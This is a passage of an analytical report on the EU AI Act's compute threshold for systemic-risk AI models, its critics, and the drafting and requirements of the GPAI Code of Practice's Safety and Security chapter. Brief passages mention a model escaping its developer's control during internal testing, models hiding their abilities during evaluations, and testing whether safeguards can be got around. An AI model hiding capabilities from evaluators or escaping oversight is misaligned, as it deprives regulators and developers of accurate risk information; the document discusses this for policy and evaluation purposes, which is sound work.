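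Heim and Koessler concede that some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless and some trained with little are dangerous. They therefore think regulators should use compute to decide who has to notify the authorities and evaluate a model, and use the results of the evaluation to decide which safeguards it needs. A law can require some safeguards as a precaution, if regulators can lift them later.

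They think the AI Act mostly follows this approach. That is a fair description of most of Article 55, since how much a provider must do about systemic risks depends on the risks it finds. But the duty to protect the model against cyberattacks applies to every model in the stricter tier, no matter how harmless the evaluation shows it to be.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) whether training compute is a good proxy for risk, and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised relevant problems but had misjudged what thresholds can do and described existing laws inaccurately.

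Their answer deals well with her first point, because a crude filter can still be useful, but less well with her second. If the threshold goes out of date, the Commission will examine the wrong models, and even good evaluations later will not help with the models it missed.

### Better algorithms

Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer can get the same result with a tenth of the compute after two and a half years. If the rate has held since the negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, a developer could have matched a 10^25 model of that time with 10^24 FLOP by mid-2026. The new model would be as capable as the ones the negotiators had in mind, but the presumption would not apply to it.

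Heim and Koessler reply that this happens gradually, so regulators have time to adjust the threshold. But the leading developers also have better algorithms, and they have been using more compute. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024.

These two trends require opposite changes to the threshold. The Commission would have to cut it by a factor of about 2.5 every year to keep covering models with a fixed level of ability, but raise it by a factor of four or five every year, for as long as the old growth rate continues, to keep covering only the leading models. Raising the threshold fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is tied to the most advanced models. The standards that the scientists asked for in October 2023 were tied to dangerous capabilities, so they are a reason to cut it.

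Heim and Koessler give other reasons for raising the threshold. Experience may show that models of a certain size pose little risk, and as computing gets cheaper, the threshold will apply to smaller companies that find the duties harder to bear. Society may also get better at dealing with attacks and failures. But more people may want to misuse AI, which would be a reason to lower the threshold.

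Scaling may also come to matter less. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that developers could run out of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers might replace it with synthetic or private data, or put more effort into methods that need less data, in which case regulators would learn less about a model from its training compute.

### Distillation

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) focuses on such methods. It comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its content.

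They object that the EU normally tries to write laws that do not favour one technology over another, and that a compute threshold does not fit this approach. One of their main examples is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one and may inherit its risks while staying below the threshold. They say that distillation is widely thought to be central to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

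How serious this gap is depends on who distils the model. Meyers and colleagues read the Commission's guidelines as counting a distilled version made by the original provider as part of the original model. If they are right, letting a developer leave out the large model's compute would be less harmful. Their reading would not help when a different company distils the model, with or without permission. The Commission could designate such a model individually, but it would first have to find out what the model can do.

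The best reply is that somebody has to train the large model first. Pistillo and colleagues point out that careful work on the most advanced models can give society time to prepare before the same abilities spread to cheaper ones. For example, if evaluators discover that a large model can find a certain kind of security hole, software companies can start closing those holes before small models can find them too. This is a sound argument for examining large models closely, but it does not show that small ones are safe to ignore, especially when there is no quick defence against a danger.

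Meyers and colleagues show that the threshold can make mistakes, but they do not estimate how often it misses a dangerous model or catches a harmless one. A replacement would also make mistakes, and without those estimates it is hard to know whether it would make fewer.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at run time

Developers also improve their models a great deal after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model tries many answers to a problem and the training process rewards the successful ones. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute. Fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14 per cent.

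A model pre-trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore perform like an unimproved model pre-trained with 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the extra training used 1 per cent as much compute as the pre-training, the official total would be 2.02 × 10^24 FLOP, still far below the threshold.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because larger models get the same improvements. If every model becomes five times better in this sense, the ones with the most compute are still the most capable. The objection is stronger when some developers are much better at this stage than others, or when they move much of their computing budget into it.

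Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, because the scaling laws describe only that phase, later training then used little compute, and downstream companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model. The Act counts later training too, which now looks like the better choice, since this phase took a considerable share of the compute for DeepSeek's R1. But adding up the operations treats them all alike, even if an operation spent on reinforcement learning improves a model's abilities much more than one spent on training with web pages.

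The threshold does not count the computation that happens when people use a model. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 can do better with more time to work on a problem. Two hospitals could build discharge-letter tools on the same model, with the same training compute. If one hospital lets its tool check each letter at length and the other requires an instant answer, the first tool is more likely to detect that the notes don't mention a dose.

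A threshold for the compute used to run a model would be hard to write. A single answer takes a tiny amount of compute compared with training, and the user or the downstream provider often decides how much to use. The total over all users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but that total reflects a model's popularity more than its abilities. A better solution is for evaluators to give a model plenty of computing time during tests, so that they see what it can do for a user who is willing to pay for it.

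### How many people depend on a model

Compute also doesn't measure where people use a model. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) argue that a compute threshold may miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch large models that hardly anyone relies on. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation stays below 10^25 FLOP. If most of a country's hospitals used tools built on it, a fault in the model could harm more patients than a fault in a much larger model that only a few laboratories use.

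Like Carey, they draw on the study of financial crises, and they expect some of the harm to come from interactions. Several AI models could fail in the same way at the same time. A model could also get into a feedback loop with the online platform it is part of, or cause lasting damage because courts or the police depend on it. A single model's training compute is not much use for predicting any of this.

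Part of this criticism is about the Act's definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues doubt that large-scale discrimination or invented facts would meet that definition. A different threshold would not solve this problem, and the longer list of criteria in Annex XIII would not fully solve it, because those criteria are used to apply the same definition.

Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as an alternative to compute. They consider it easier to measure and much harder to manipulate, and it would not go out of date when developers change their methods. The Commission can already take the number of users into account when it designates a model individually.

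Setting the threshold by number of users would work well for some harms. If a model drafts letters for patients, for example, each additional patient is another chance for it to make up a dose. But a single user could do great harm with a recipe for a pathogen, and a model could escape its developer's control during internal testing, before it has any users. The number of users would therefore be a poor replacement for compute if the law is meant to address what Bengio and his colleagues feared most. Heim and Koessler suggest combining the two measures, so that the law also covers the most widely used models.

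### What Hacker and Bengio said about the number

Philipp Hacker first criticised the threshold for being too high. Two days after the political agreement, he wrote in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) that, as far as he knew, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24, which would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He thought models of that size already posed security risks that companies should not be left to manage alone. He also proposed banning full downloads of well-performing models, starting at around 10^23 FLOP.

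He was arguing for a stricter compute threshold in 2023, but by 2025 he doubted the method. He wrote with Kasirzadeh and Edwards that advances in reinforcement learning and efficiency had called it into question even before it was properly implemented, citing, among other papers, one he wrote with Holweg. His complaint that the tier was nearly empty is now outdated, because dozens of models have since passed 10^25. But his concern about smaller models has become more serious if algorithms have improved as fast as the estimates suggest.

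The October 2023 proposal by Bengio, Russell and their co-authors is compatible with using compute to identify the models and using capability tests to decide what to do about them.

Bengio was later among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a "rebuttal mechanism", according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The French and German governments, which he had opposed in 2023, were also asking for a revision. They wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, but Bengio's support for a revision does not necessarily mean he wanted a higher one too.

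A provider can already contest its classification, but Meyers and colleagues note that the Act expects such objections to succeed only "exceptionally". The experts who asked for a rebuttal mechanism may have wanted an easier way to remove the classification from large models that turn out to be ordinary. That would suit a threshold meant to select models for closer examination, since an examination is of limited use if its result can hardly ever change a model's status.

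### The alternatives

Each alternative gives the Commission its information at a different time and has its own gaps.

| What would trigger the stricter duties | When the Commission could know | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Before training | Capable models trained with less compute, including many that are above the present threshold |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Before training | Dangerous models that are smaller still; it would also catch many ordinary ones |
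| Compute adjusted for better algorithms | Before training, if developers disclose their methods | Skills that come from distillation or from longer computation at run time |
| Results of capability tests | After training | Abilities that the testers did not look for |
| Number of users | After release | Dangerous models with few users, or none yet |
| Size or spending of the developer | At any time | A dangerous model from a small company |

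*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission with no named author in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for the threshold to be raised to 10^26 FLOP before the duties began to apply in August 2025. It argued that the existing threshold covers less capable models than the legislators intended. Spain's plan and the American executive order also used 10^26 FLOP.

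Epoch AI estimates that both Mistral models above the present threshold are well below 10^26, as is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore have released Mistral, the only European company on Epoch's list, from the stricter duties, though this does not make the proposal wrong.

The submission also proposed letting companies choose a classification based on capabilities. It favoured capability tests in the long run but acknowledged that benchmarks do not yet provide legal certainty, because models soon reach the top scores, new tests replace old ones and there is no standard procedure. It described compute as a more reliable measure than the amount of training data, because data quality matters more than quantity. Making the tests optional is a weakness, because a company with a large but mediocre model would choose the tests and one with a small but dangerous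 model would choose compute, so both would avoid the stricter duties.

Using both compute and capability tests would be more sensible. The Commission could use compute to decide which models providers must test early, then use the results to exempt harmless models and add dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler recommend combinations like this if compute becomes a worse proxy for risk. They do not think capability tests can replace compute as the first filter yet, because the tests are harder to carry out and come later.

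Scientists also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for progress in algorithms. If a developer's algorithms are four times as efficient as those of a reference year, 5 × 10^24 operations count as 2 × 10^25. This would correct for the algorithmic progress that makes a fixed threshold go out of date. But efficiency gains are hard to measure, because developers keep their best methods secret and an improvement may help with mathematics but not with biology.

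Rules could also apply to the developer as a whole. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) mentions this approach, along with qualitative criteria, as a possible way to address the weaknesses of compute as a measure. A company above a certain size or research budget would then have to manage the risks of all its advanced models, and could not avoid its duties by dividing its work among several smaller models. But the rules would not cover a small company that distilled a dangerous model from someone else's. The compute threshold already works partly like a rule about companies, because usually only a well-funded company can afford to reach it.

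### Has the number changed?

The Commission has long accepted that the 10^25 FLOP threshold should change over time. After DeepSeek's success, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He said that the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. Only the benchmarks would address both observations, because the number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, while DeepSeek's efficiency is a reason to lower it.

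In July 2025 the Commission planned to tell the member states about an update to the threshold at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission preferred to make the change on its own, through a delegated act, and to keep it separate from its wider effort to simplify digital laws.

That November, Meyers and colleagues recommended that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute altogether. They thought the threshold had helped get the law started by avoiding a long argument about criteria. But they worried that companies and officials would spend their time counting operations instead of asking whether a model was dangerous. They expected the AI Office to gain enough experience to judge models on better evidence, since only a manageable number of companies would be involved. This seems optimistic if each company releases many models, and the LexisNexis article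 had already described the Commission as short of resources.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, and it was unclear whether that work would still happen in 2026. Changing the threshold is quicker than developing criteria, but without better criteria the Commission would remain just as dependent on compute.

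By April the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months. He also saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. A developer planning a training run months ahead needs to know which duties will apply when the run ends.

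The Digital Omnibus was another opportunity to change the compute threshold, but the rules for GPAI models continued as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 floating-point operations when the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The threshold was apparently unchanged in September, when Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel called for a review in an interview with Taiwan's Central News Agency (*歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*). He expected hundreds of models to pass the threshold in the next few years and did not know how the Commission would supervise them all.

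There is no sign of a change since then. The scientific panel met on 23 November to plan its first work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* names evaluations among the topics, but not the threshold. The Commission will need evaluations if it wants to supplement compute with capability tests.

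## How the code of practice was drafted, and by whom

The AI Office organised the code of practice and selected thirteen outside experts (five chairs and eight vice-chairs) to write it. They started work in October 2024 and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

### The nine authors of the Safety and Security chapter

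The experts divided the work among four groups. Working Group 1 wrote the rules on transparency and copyright, which apply to all GPAI models. One of its vice-chairs was Rishi Bommasani, lead author of the 2021 Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model". The other three groups wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The title page of the final chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists nine people.

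| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Governance risk mitigation | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Samwald's group covered how a company finds and measures its model's risks. Bengio's group covered safeguards, protection against theft and the decision whether to release a model. Schaake's group covered responsibilities inside the company, outside assessors, incident reports and whistleblowers. Schaake's group, not Bengio's, therefore covered the independent testing that Bengio and his co-authors had demanded in Le Monde, although all nine signed the notes that introduce this part of the drafts.

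*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, briefly describes most of them. Samwald is a professor in Austria who works on evaluations of AI models, and Ziosi is at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Rajkumar co-founded the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and Zacherl was one of its early staff. Anderljung comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim and Koessler made their case for compute thresholds. Reuel was a doctoral student at Stanford. Schaake, a fellow at Stanford and a former member of the European Parliament, had the most political experience.

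At least two of the nine had campaigned in November 2023. Bengio had signed the article in Le Monde, and Privitera had argued in the German press for strict rules on the strongest models. They were now in the same group, writing a code that companies could decline to sign. The code had independent authors and a binding law behind it, so this was less of a reversal than it may seem.

### Who commented on the drafts

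According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, over 1,000 stakeholders took part, including AI developers, other companies, academics and civil society groups. In their opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), the chairs counted 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

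The companies that would have to follow the code also had their own workshops with the chairs, and representatives of the member states and the Parliament met the chairs separately. When the third draft came out, the European Commission announced that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations and downstream companies to additional workshops, but by then only one round of drafting remained.

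Giving model providers more time makes practical sense because they know which tests they can carry out, and a voluntary code achieves little if they all refuse to sign it. But being able to refuse also gives them leverage that a patients' association or a group of authors doesn't have. The changes between the drafts are better evidence of how much this mattered than the number of submissions from each side, especially since the chairs explained many of the changes.

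| Version | Systemic risks that companies must assess | Outside evaluation before release | Risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Companies ensure sufficient testing by independent experts | Discrimination is on the main list. Companies may add large-scale invasions of privacy |
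| December 2024 | Five risks, with automated AI research now part of "loss of human oversight" | Only for risks where the company can't show that its model adds nothing to existing dangers, or lacks the expertise to assess them | Illegal discrimination stays on the main list. Companies must consider privacy and abusive images |
| March 2025 | Four risks, without discrimination | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe | All on a secondary list for "potential consideration" |
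| July 2025 | The same four | Required, with exceptions | Companies must consider them when they look for further systemic risks |

### From six systemic risks to four

The Act's articles don't list systemic risks, so the chairs wrote a list in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). It included loss of control, and it had a separate entry for models that automate AI research, because they could speed up AI development unpredictably. Both risks had been peripheral in the public appeals a year earlier.

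The chairs published their reasons for the selection in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). They looked for risks that were specific to the most capable models, and for harm that could spread quickly, be hard to reverse or come from a small group of people. Their practical criteria were that the risk was recognised in major international reports, that model providers could assess it, and that someone had already shown that parts of it could be assessed.

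These practical criteria lend some support to Samuel Carey's suspicion that the code would drift towards risks that engineers can measure. But measurability can't have been the deciding factor, because loss of control, probably the hardest of the six to measure, survived every draft, while discrimination did not, even though researchers have had tests for it for years. In March the chairs dropped the practical criteria from the text, on the grounds that these might change and depended on the individual company.

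In the December draft, the AI Office inserted a box suggesting that the list of systemic risks might belong in the Office's own guidelines, which could have taken it out of the chairs' control. The Office pointed out that systemic risk is a basic concept of the Act and must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the code. This was a fair legal point, because a company should not be able to choose a definition by choosing whether to sign. The list nevertheless stayed in the code.

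Critics attacked the list from opposite sides. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, warned after the first draft that attention to some of the categories would leave too few resources for risks with more recent evidence. In March, just after the third draft appeared, it complained that the chairs had enshrined two of the "most problematic" categories and weakened transparency, to the disadvantage of smaller organisations.

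An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, took the providers' side and argued for shortening the list further. It said that harmful manipulation is not specific to highly capable models. Whether a chatbot manipulates people depends largely on how a company deploys it, and the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. The chairs had used much the same reasoning to remove discrimination, but they kept manipulation on the list. In the March draft, they had narrowed it to cases where a model distorts people's decisions, particularly over a long conversation, and causes serious, large-scale harm. That is closer to a capability of advanced models than the disinformation in the November draft, though the distinction is not very sharp.

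### Outside evaluation

In November 2024 the chairs asked companies to ensure sufficient independent testing, for instance by the AI Office, before release. The Decoder pointed out that the Act did not yet provide for such external audits. The code was thus about to bring back audits that the negotiators had left out in December 2023.

Providers objected that there were too few qualified outside assessors and that requiring them could turn into a system of prior approval. Others wanted outside testing to be compulsory and stricter. The chairs described both positions in the second draft and chose a conditional rule. A company would need outside assessors for a particular risk if it could not show that its model was no more dangerous than those already on the EU market, or if it lacked the knowledge to judge. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could do the assessment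 itself and explain why.

A developer that slightly improves a model hospitals have used for a year could probably skip the outside assessment by showing that the new version has no new dangerous abilities. If the new version could find security holes in hospital networks without help, the developer would need an outsider to examine that risk. The developer could still release the model against the outsider's advice if it recorded its disagreement in its report to the AI Office. The chairs stressed this point to reassure companies, and also let them submit the report as late as the day of release.

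The chairs stated the requirement more firmly in the third draft, under which companies would commit to obtaining independent assessments before releasing a model unless it counted as sufficiently safe. The unsigned industry paper asked the chairs to make this commitment voluntary, because a recital in the Act leaves the choice of testers to the provider. This reading of the Act is convincing, but a company that prefers its own testers doesn't have to sign the code.

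Samwald and colleagues explain in an appendix that the final chapter keeps the requirement, with exceptions. This is less than the Le Monde group had wanted, but more than it would have got from the Act alone.

The scientists' demand for licences was less successful. Under the November draft, companies would have had to state in advance when a decision to develop or release a model would need authorisation from outsiders such as the AI Office. By March the chairs had added a note that companies did not have to get authorisation or outside advice, but only had to be open about whether they sought any.

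The incident reporting rules changed in a similar way at first. The chairs initially wanted companies to report near misses as well as serious incidents, but in December they only encouraged reporting near misses. According to the industry paper, the March draft still contained duties to track and report near misses, and the paper included a request that the chairs remove them.

### Fundamental rights and the negotiators' letter

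The third draft, published in March, caused the biggest dispute. The chairs moved discrimination from the main list of risks to a secondary list for companies' "potential consideration", which also included privacy, freedom of expression, and images of child abuse or non-consensual intimate images. The chairs wrote in the draft that they took these risks seriously but that other parts of the Act, or other laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, dealt with them better.

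The model used by the firm with the discharge letters might write shorter and less careful instructions for patients with foreign names. The November and December drafts would have required a developer in the stricter tier to look for large-scale discrimination of this kind, but the March draft let it decide not to. The chairs were right that other laws exist, but those laws don't cover everything the developer could stop looking for. Data protection law would hardly help a patient who received poor instructions, and the Act's rules for AI systems would help only if the tool counted as high-risk.

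On 18 March the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions fundamental rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, says it told the AI Office that the draft was moving further from the spirit of the Act. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations acknowledged the chairs' work but told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for digital policy, that the code could not abandon fundamental rights and the protection of children.

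In March 2025, Virkkunen also received a letter from eight of the politicians who had negotiated the Act. The signatories included Axel Voss, as well as Brando Benifei and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Parliament and the Council. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become entirely voluntary, which they said they had never intended. Their examples included a widely used model whose provider adopts extreme political positions or makes it easier to manipulate an election.

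The negotiators argued that the chairs had confused two steps in the Act. First, a model's capabilities help determine whether it belongs in the stricter tier. Once it does, its provider has to assess all the systemic risks it poses, whether or not they come from its most advanced abilities. The negotiators added that only the legislature may settle the essential content of a law, so a code can't narrow it. They asked Virkkunen to reject any code that did so.

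The text of the Act does not fully support them, because its definition of systemic risk ties that risk to high-impact capabilities. A weaker model can also discriminate against patients with foreign names, so the chairs had a reason to leave discrimination off the main list. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and a recital mentions discrimination and threats to privacy. It is hard to believe that the legislators included all this and meant to let companies decide whether to consider it. What the negotiators intended is also weaker evidence than the text they agreed on, particularly when they describe it more than a year later.

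The chairs made a partial concession in the final chapter. It keeps the same four risks on its main list, but also requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole when identifying other systemic risks from their models. A company can still conclude that none of these risks is systemic. The change restores a duty to consider them, as in the December draft, but does not put discrimination back on the main list.

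### The call for a two-year pause

In early July 2025, about a week before the code came out, chief executives of large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Leaders of both companies had opposed the Parliament's rules in 2023. The chief executives wanted the pause to cover the duties for GPAI models as well as those for high-risk systems, and argued that the rules were still unclear and overlapped with others.

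The Commission published the code on 10 July, ten weeks late, and kept 2 August as the date when the duties for GPAI models began to apply. A company that wanted to follow the code therefore had just over three weeks to study the final text. Those who wanted a two-year pause had a point about the late publication, but anyone who had read the drafts already knew most of the code's contents, and a ten-week delay does little to justify a pause that long.

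### Were the chairs independent?

The AI Office said it had chosen the chairs partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests. That is a meaningful safeguard in a field where many experts work for the companies or advise them. The chairs still had opinions, however. Bengio had warned of human extinction, and several of his colleagues came from the fairly small community of researchers who work on the dangers of advanced AI. A group led by discrimination lawyers would probably have produced a different list of risks.

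A statement by the chairs accompanied the final text and appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In it, they wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", though they also considered their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Most of the statement lists things they wanted but could not decide.

They wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. They asked for a way for whistleblowers to report to the AI Office, and for a unit to follow developments at the frontier of AI, since nobody in the office had that job. They agreed with other experts that the office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people. They cited the British AI Security Institute as a model for recruitment but did not mention that two of them had helped to build it.

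The chairs also complained about the compute threshold. They had repeatedly told the AI Office that they were writing the code for about 5 to 15 providers. Going by Epoch AI's list, that number was still about right in mid-2025, but the chairs did not expect it to last. They therefore wanted the Commission to update the threshold and let companies quickly contest their classification.

Bengio thus wanted to keep the stricter tier small, but only the Commission could change the threshold. The chairs had written demanding rules for a few frontier companies, and had already warned in the first draft that they might have to rewrite those rules if the number of companies grew. Privitera had made a similar argument in November 2023.

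In practice the chairs decided a lot within these limits. The European Commission describes the code as three separately authored chapters, and the chairs chose which risks went on the first list and where to compromise when companies and civil society groups made opposing demands. The chairs could not make companies sign, and the AI Office and the member states had to judge whether the code was adequate. Both the negotiators and the civil society groups sent their letters of March 2025 to Virkkunen, which suggests that they thought the Commission, rather than the chairs, would make the final decision.

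## What the code's Safety and Security chapter requires

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter make ten commitments, which expand the brief duties in Article 55 into a process that starts before training and continues after release. A company can sign the code without this chapter, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it then loses the easier way to show that it meets those duties.

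Suppose a developer has signed the chapter and plans to train a model called Alder using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027 and wants to release Alder on 1 September. The firm with the discharge letters hopes to build the next version of its hospital tool on Alder.

### The framework and its risk tiers

The developer first needs a safety and security framework, which describes how it manages systemic risks across its models. Under the chapter (Samwald et al.), the developer must approve the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before release. Alder's framework must therefore be ready by 29 March. The developer must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

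The risk tiers are the most important part of the framework. A tier is a level of ability that the company links in advance to a level of risk. Every company has to define tiers for the four risks named in the chapter, one of which is loss of control. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached. For hacking, Alder's developer might define a first tier as finding security holes in ordinary software and a second as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. Each company also has to outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers don't suit them.

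The chapter doesn't set risk tiers, so each developer defines its own. The developer must explain in its framework why these tiers would keep the risk acceptable, so the AI Office can check the reasoning.

The developer must also forecast when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its existing models. For example, if its best model is in the first hacking tier, it might put the chance of reaching the second at 30 per cent by the end of 2027 and 70 per cent a year later. It can give a range of dates instead. It must state the assumptions and uncertainties behind its forecast, and may draw on forecasts made with other companies.

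The AI Office and the companies that signed the code discuss such questions in a signatory taskforce. At its third meeting, participants considered combining the companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. This could help the AI Office plan ahead, and it would reduce the effect of any one company's wishful thinking. But each company defines its own tiers, so one developer's second hacking tier may be another's third. The combined forecast would be of little use unless the companies first agreed on common definitions.

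As in the March 2025 draft, the developer must also disclose whether outsiders such as governments have any say in its decisions to go ahead with a model.

### Finding and measuring the risks

The developer always has to assess the four named risks and search for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter lists a model's tendency to make things up among possible sources of risk, so the developer should at least consider what happens if hospitals rely on Alder and it invents doses. The developer can decide that this risk isn't systemic, but it has to describe to the AI Office how it chose which risks to treat as systemic.

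For each systemic risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one scenario for Alder, a criminal group uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer works out the steps the group would need to take, from finding a way into the network to disabling the backups, and where Alder could help. The developer's testers then measure how well Alder performs those steps.

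The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration, because a fixed set of questions can miss abilities that nobody expected. The testers also have to:

- match the skills and resources of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario;
- give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products;
- reduce the risk that the model hides its abilities during a test;
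- check whether the safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them.

Evaluators need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards if one exists. Otherwise, they might mistake a model's refusal to write malware for an inability to write it. They also need enough computing power and time, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Requiring these resources partly makes up for the compute threshold, which ignores computation at run time.

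Finally, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents this as progress because companies had typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk. But the chapter allows a one-word rating such as "moderate" instead of a number, so this is progress only if companies take it seriously.

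The developer chooses the tests and how to estimate the risks. The AI Office receives all the results that matter for understanding the risks, an explanation of how the developer scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are enough to see whether a test makes sense, but not to verify a score, so the AI Office can ask for more.

### When outsiders have to test the model

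Independent outside evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk before release, with two exceptions.

The first exception applies when the developer can't find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and contacted the candidates promptly. It can then release the model without an outside test, but has to treat the missing test as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

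The second is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, the speaker uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as an example. A company that trains all three together can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and apply similar safeguards to the others, without repeating all the work for each.

The reference model must have been through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well, which in practice usually means having built it, and there must be no good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible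 or harmless differences, and nothing else known about it may suggest a materially greater risk.

The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. If Alder is much better at hacking than the developer's previous model but no better at manipulating people, the developer needs outside evaluators for hacking but may be able to skip them for manipulation. If the previous model later stops qualifying as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

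Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the chapter's assessment, which is a weak point. This hardly matters for the most capable models, since a frontier model of 2027 would presumably score well above anything released two years earlier. But it could matter for a mediocre model that is in the stricter tier only because of its training compute.

The developer also chooses its outside evaluators. They must be experts in the risk they evaluate, have proper information security and be financially and managerially independent of the company. But the company may pay for the work, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements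 for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the participants' suggestions included criteria for financial independence. A public scoring system would make it harder for a company to present a lenient evaluator as qualified.

After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to Alder, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless Alder counts as similarly safe for the risk in question. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules for responsible disclosure, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It also selects these evaluators, but must publish its criteria.

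The AI Office is considering embedded evaluations, a more intrusive kind of testing that the chapter doesn't require. Outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's to a company's internal models, staff and documents for an extended period. This could help with risks that a test of a finished model misses, such as those that arise when a developer uses an unreleased model for its own research. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces a workshop on the subject for January 2027. It leaves open what the evaluators should see, how long they should stay and when a company could withhold their findings.

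### Deciding whether to go ahead

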